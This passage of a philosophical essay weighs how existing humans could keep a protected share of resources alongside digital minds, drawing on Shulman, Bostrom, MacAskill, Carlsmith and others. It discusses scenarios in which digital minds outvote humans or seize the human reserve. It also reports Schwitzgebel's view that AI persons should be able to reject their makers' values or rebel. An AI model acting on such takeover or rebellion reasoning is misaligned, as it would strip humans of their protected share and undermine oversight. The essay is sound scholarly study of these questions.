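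0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9989.

The split comes out best for any confidence in the human-centred view between about 0.01% and 91%.

Scoring both views from 0 to 1 assumes that their stakes are equal, but they seem unequal on Häggström's numbers. If the total view's stakes are a billion times greater, the split is worth choosing only if the planner is almost certain that only humans matter. A reserve the size of Earth does much better. If it also scores 0.9 on the human-centred view, a one-in-a-billion chance that this view is correct is enough to justify the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would still give everything to super-beneficiaries. They find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans, even if one thinks this probably isn't the best use of resources.

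Another reply is that people may favour their own kind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most people already accept special protection for minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. These examples support giving humans a modest reserve more than they support letting humans keep a galaxy.

Some contractarian theories, which base morality on agreements that people would accept, might entitle humans to a large share if humans had most of the power when making the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this comes close to saying that might makes right. Relying on such a theory would also be dangerous for humans, since it would entitle them to very little once digital minds had the power.

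Bargaining can justify a reserve even to someone who sees no moral reason for it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between people who want to preserve nature and people who want to reduce wild animal suffering. Each side has an expected value of 50 if they fight for control, but gets 60 for certain if they agree to reduce suffering in the ways that disturb nature least.

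Shulman and Bostrom's split offers much larger gains. If humans and maximisers each had a 50% chance of winning everything, both would expect 50 out of 100 from a fight, while the split would give humans about 90 and maximisers 99.99. Humans should accept it unless their chance of winning is above 90%, and maximisers should too unless humans' chance is below 0.01%. This explains why a maximiser might sign such a deal, but it doesn't answer Häggström, whose programmer has nobody to bargain with. Humans should also therefore negotiate while they still have something to offer.

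### Trade between people with different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the case for bargaining in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Their analogy is a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because the owners would rather have the money. Similarly, if most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a few were total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies. Both groups would get a future close to the best possible by their own standards.

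Keeping human bodies is well suited to such a trade because people who want this tend to care about this solar system and the near future, while total utilitarians don't mind where or when well-being occurs. Trade can also work when the two groups want the same resources, if one use serves both. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom could agree to create beings who are very happy and very wise.

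The gains from compromise shrink when each side wants as much as possible of a different thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who care about worship but have different gods. These two believers may find it harder to compromise with each other than with an environmentalist, because no act of worship serves both gods. Likewise, someone who wants to fill the universe with human families and someone who wants to fill it with hedonium can divide the galaxies, but each galaxy one gets is a loss to the other.

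The *Better Futures Discussion Thread* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with the hope for a worthy successor that is radically different from us. A reserve satisfies the "humanity forever" view if it requires only that human societies survive somewhere, but not if it requires human values to guide the whole future.

Timing also matters because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, people may be easy to satisfy while they still lack ordinary comforts. Once they are extremely rich, they may care mainly about goals that always require more resources. A majority could also ban something it doesn't value but a minority values greatly, so trade needs rules that let minorities keep and use what they own.

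### Threats

The greatest danger to trade is extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

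A human reserve would be an obvious target for extortion. Anyone who wanted its resources could threaten its inhabitants, and the more the reserve's protectors cared about those inhabitants, the more they would give up to keep them safe. The protectors would gain little by making a similar threat against an agent that wants only paperclips.

Threats that people do carry out could ruin the future using few resources. Suppose that pain and pleasure take equal energy to produce, and that a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness. If threats consume 5% of all resources and the rest goes to happy lives, the future has a net value of

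95 − 10 × 5 = 45,

or 45% of what it could have been. At just over 9%, nothing is left. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats would be worth a great deal, though they warn that they haven't studied the subject in depth. They also doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

### Money, children and votes

Shulman and Bostrom think a fair division would be harder to maintain than to describe, even if everybody accepted it, because many ordinary political principles would gradually transfer the human share to digital minds.

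There may be some time to prepare. Many of the specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that anyone would create super-beneficiaries within ten years of the first digital mind, because the engineering would be difficult and companies would have little commercial reason to do it. But digital minds could overwhelm existing institutions by their numbers alone, even if none of them were super-beneficiaries.

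The simplest example is the equal basic income that shrinks until humans can't live on it. Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits because they have greater needs, and few consider this unfair to anyone else. By the same reasoning, a state could pay humans more because bodies are expensive.

That is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but the state could still run out of money. Suppose it can afford to support twice the current human population, and a human costs as much as 120 digital minds. After supporting eight billion humans, it could also support 960 billion digital minds. A digital population that starts at one million and doubles every month would pass that number in 20 months. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction almost immediately.

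Such limits need not single out digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if anyone could tip garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or by requiring parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs. Even if the bond rule were the same for everyone, it would favour digital minds, because a digital child would need a much smaller bond. Permits would protect the human share better, as long as they limited human population growth too.

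Voting raises the same problem. If a digital mind and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, they would have more votes than eight billion humans after 33 days. *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are easy to count and that each remains one individual in one body. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share one vote with their copies.

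This would stop someone from winning an election by copying themselves the week before, but it would seem less fair as time passed. After 50 years, two copies might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would have as much reason as anyone to want a full vote. People could also easily evade the rule by making new minds that weren't quite copies.

Denying digital minds the vote altogether would avoid these difficulties, but it would be unjust. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, a digital mind with psychology much like a human adult's, who has no say in the rules she lives under. She can't vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract, and her makers don't allow her to form political opinions.

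*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests starting by giving digital minds rights against interference, including rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. It also warns that some rights could help digital minds take over by giving them more legitimate power. Property rights could protect both groups, because digital minds who owned property would have a reason to defend the law that also protected human owners. But if digital minds formed a large majority of voters, they could change that law.

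Self-interest might not stop digital minds from taking humans' protected share. *Artificial Persons* draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that cooperation under fair rules makes sense when people live together and none has so much that they don't need the others. Digital minds still need energy, but they may not need anything from humans. Humans would then have to rely on digital minds' sense of justice, or on institutions that nobody could easily change.

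### Could a treaty last?

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could make such institutions possible. A "treaty bot" would be an AI that two groups trusted to enforce an agreement permanently, and exact copying would prevent its commitment from fading between generations. The groups could build it together, or the less capable group could design it and the more capable one inspect it. The second method makes it harder for the more capable group to hide a flaw, but it fails if the less capable group can't design a good enough AI. That is a serious problem for humans if they wait until digital minds far surpass them.

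The protection would have to be very reliable because digital societies could change quickly. Suppose they think and act a thousand times faster than we do and have one revolution, war or mass confiscation per century of their own time. An 80-year human life would span 800 such upheavals. If each had a 1% chance of destroying the human share, the share would have about a one in 3,000 chance of surviving that long. For it to have a 99% chance of surviving, the risk per upheaval would have to be about one in 80,000.

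### Designing minds that agree

Shulman and Bostrom's other approach is to make most digital minds happy and give them a lasting wish to protect the arrangement, including when they design later generations. They ask whether it is wrong to create people who will consent to our privileges. Many people would object if parents edited a child's genes to make the child obedient, even if the child grew up happy.

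Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child to be obedient and designing a digital mind to respect the human share. A human child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have other desires that conflict with obedience, and so feel guilty or frustrated, while a digital mind could respect the human share without inner conflict and otherwise live as it liked.

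The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) would not accept the lack of a natural starting point as an excuse. He argues that we make artefacts for our own purposes, so making a digital person treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this is wrong even if we make the person so that they can live freely, because we have no right to choose anyone's basic purposes. If he is right, nobody should create super-beneficiaries, and humans would not need to share with them. But the argument seems too strong. Parents sometimes have a child hoping the child will live freely, and it's hard to see how that hope alone wrongs the child.

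*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) makes a narrower argument about digital minds that are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving us and want nothing else. Bales thinks that creating them would damage their autonomy, for two reasons. All their goals would depend on someone else's, like those of a wife who wants only what her husband wants. And they would have those goals because it suited their creators. Bales allows that a designed being could be autonomous if its designers chose its goals for its own good and left it free to decide how to pursue them.

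A super-beneficiary that kept 99.99% of the resources and left humans alone would hardly be a servant. It could have its own friends, projects and ambitions, as a person can while respecting the neighbours' property, so Bales's first reason doesn't apply. His second still has some force if humans instilled this respect in it for their own benefit, though less if the arrangement is also fair and spares digital minds a war.

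Stephen Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve. He has compared them to people who are content to work as dishwashers. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, replies that a contented dishwasher can still quit if conditions become bad. He argues that any digital mind with the moral standing of a human should understand its own worth and be able to reject its makers' values, or even rebel if they oppress it. His example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is happy to sacrifice herself for the girl she looks after. Schwitzgebel thinks her happiness doesn't justify creating her that way.

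Such minds could freely choose to respect a human reserve, especially a small one. But Schwitzgebel thinks that creators can't and shouldn't guarantee what an autonomous person will value, so he would object to making digital minds unable to change their views. Humans would then depend on most digital minds continuing to find the arrangement fair. That is a reason to ask for 0.01% instead of 10%, and to treat digital minds well from the start. Schwitzgebel allows an exception if creating one obedient superintelligence were the only way to save humanity.

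Bostrom and Shulman agree that engineered consent isn't enough to protect digital minds. Someone could design a mind that approved of its own misery, or make millions of copies of an unusually compliant mind and exploit them. Designers should therefore make minds that both say they are glad to exist and have good lives.

### Rivals who only want to expand

A human share also has to survive competition from civilisations that never agreed to it. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that caring about good lives need not slow a civilisation down. He compared Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, with Locusts, who only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can spread just as fast if they wait to create good lives until they have reached the farthest accessible galaxies.

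The Eudaimonians' probes would need instructions for what to do later, but these might add only a billionth to the data on board, and data would be a small part of each probe's mass. Shulman supposed that this might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the Locusts could not gain much more than this, though in an endless universe the difference would eventually matter. Error-correcting codes could prevent the instructions from changing along the way.

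One commenter replied that the plan takes great foresight and self-control, since the Eudaimonians have to compete ruthlessly for billions of years and then stop. Shulman answered that it's easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. His argument works equally well for people who want human bodies, because their probes needn't carry humans. But it doesn't protect people already alive on Earth, who can't wait billions of years for a society to start caring about them.

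Joe Carlsmith, who also wrote Open Philanthropy's report on the brain's computing power, explored such weaknesses in a 2025 talk. He thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, but that human values might still compete. He compares this to parents who hire a guard because they love their children. The children are protected without having to fight anyone themselves. Similarly, humans could survive if highly capable AI systems worked to protect them.

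Carlsmith doubts that such values can always keep up, though. A civilisation that protects frail humans has a weakness its rivals lack. One that refuses to lie, or that stops to consider whether its plan is right, may lose to a rival that does neither. Locusts could burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would hesitate. Two civilisations that want to use galaxies can agree not to waste them, but they have nothing to offer Locusts, who want to burn the resources.

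How much the Locusts could take depends partly on whether it's easier to attack or defend in space. In a discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter estimated about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, since an attacker must send forces across enormous distances. On that estimate, letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter added that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. Habitats full of people would be too, and their inhabitants, unlike digital minds, couldn't be restored from backups.

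Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating Locusts, but he finds the control needed to enforce them frightening. An authority that could stop anyone in the galaxy from building Locusts could also seize the human reserve, and it might prevent harmless experiments and moral progress. Bostrom and Shulman propose that several groups jointly control any automated police or army, so that no single group can use it to take power.
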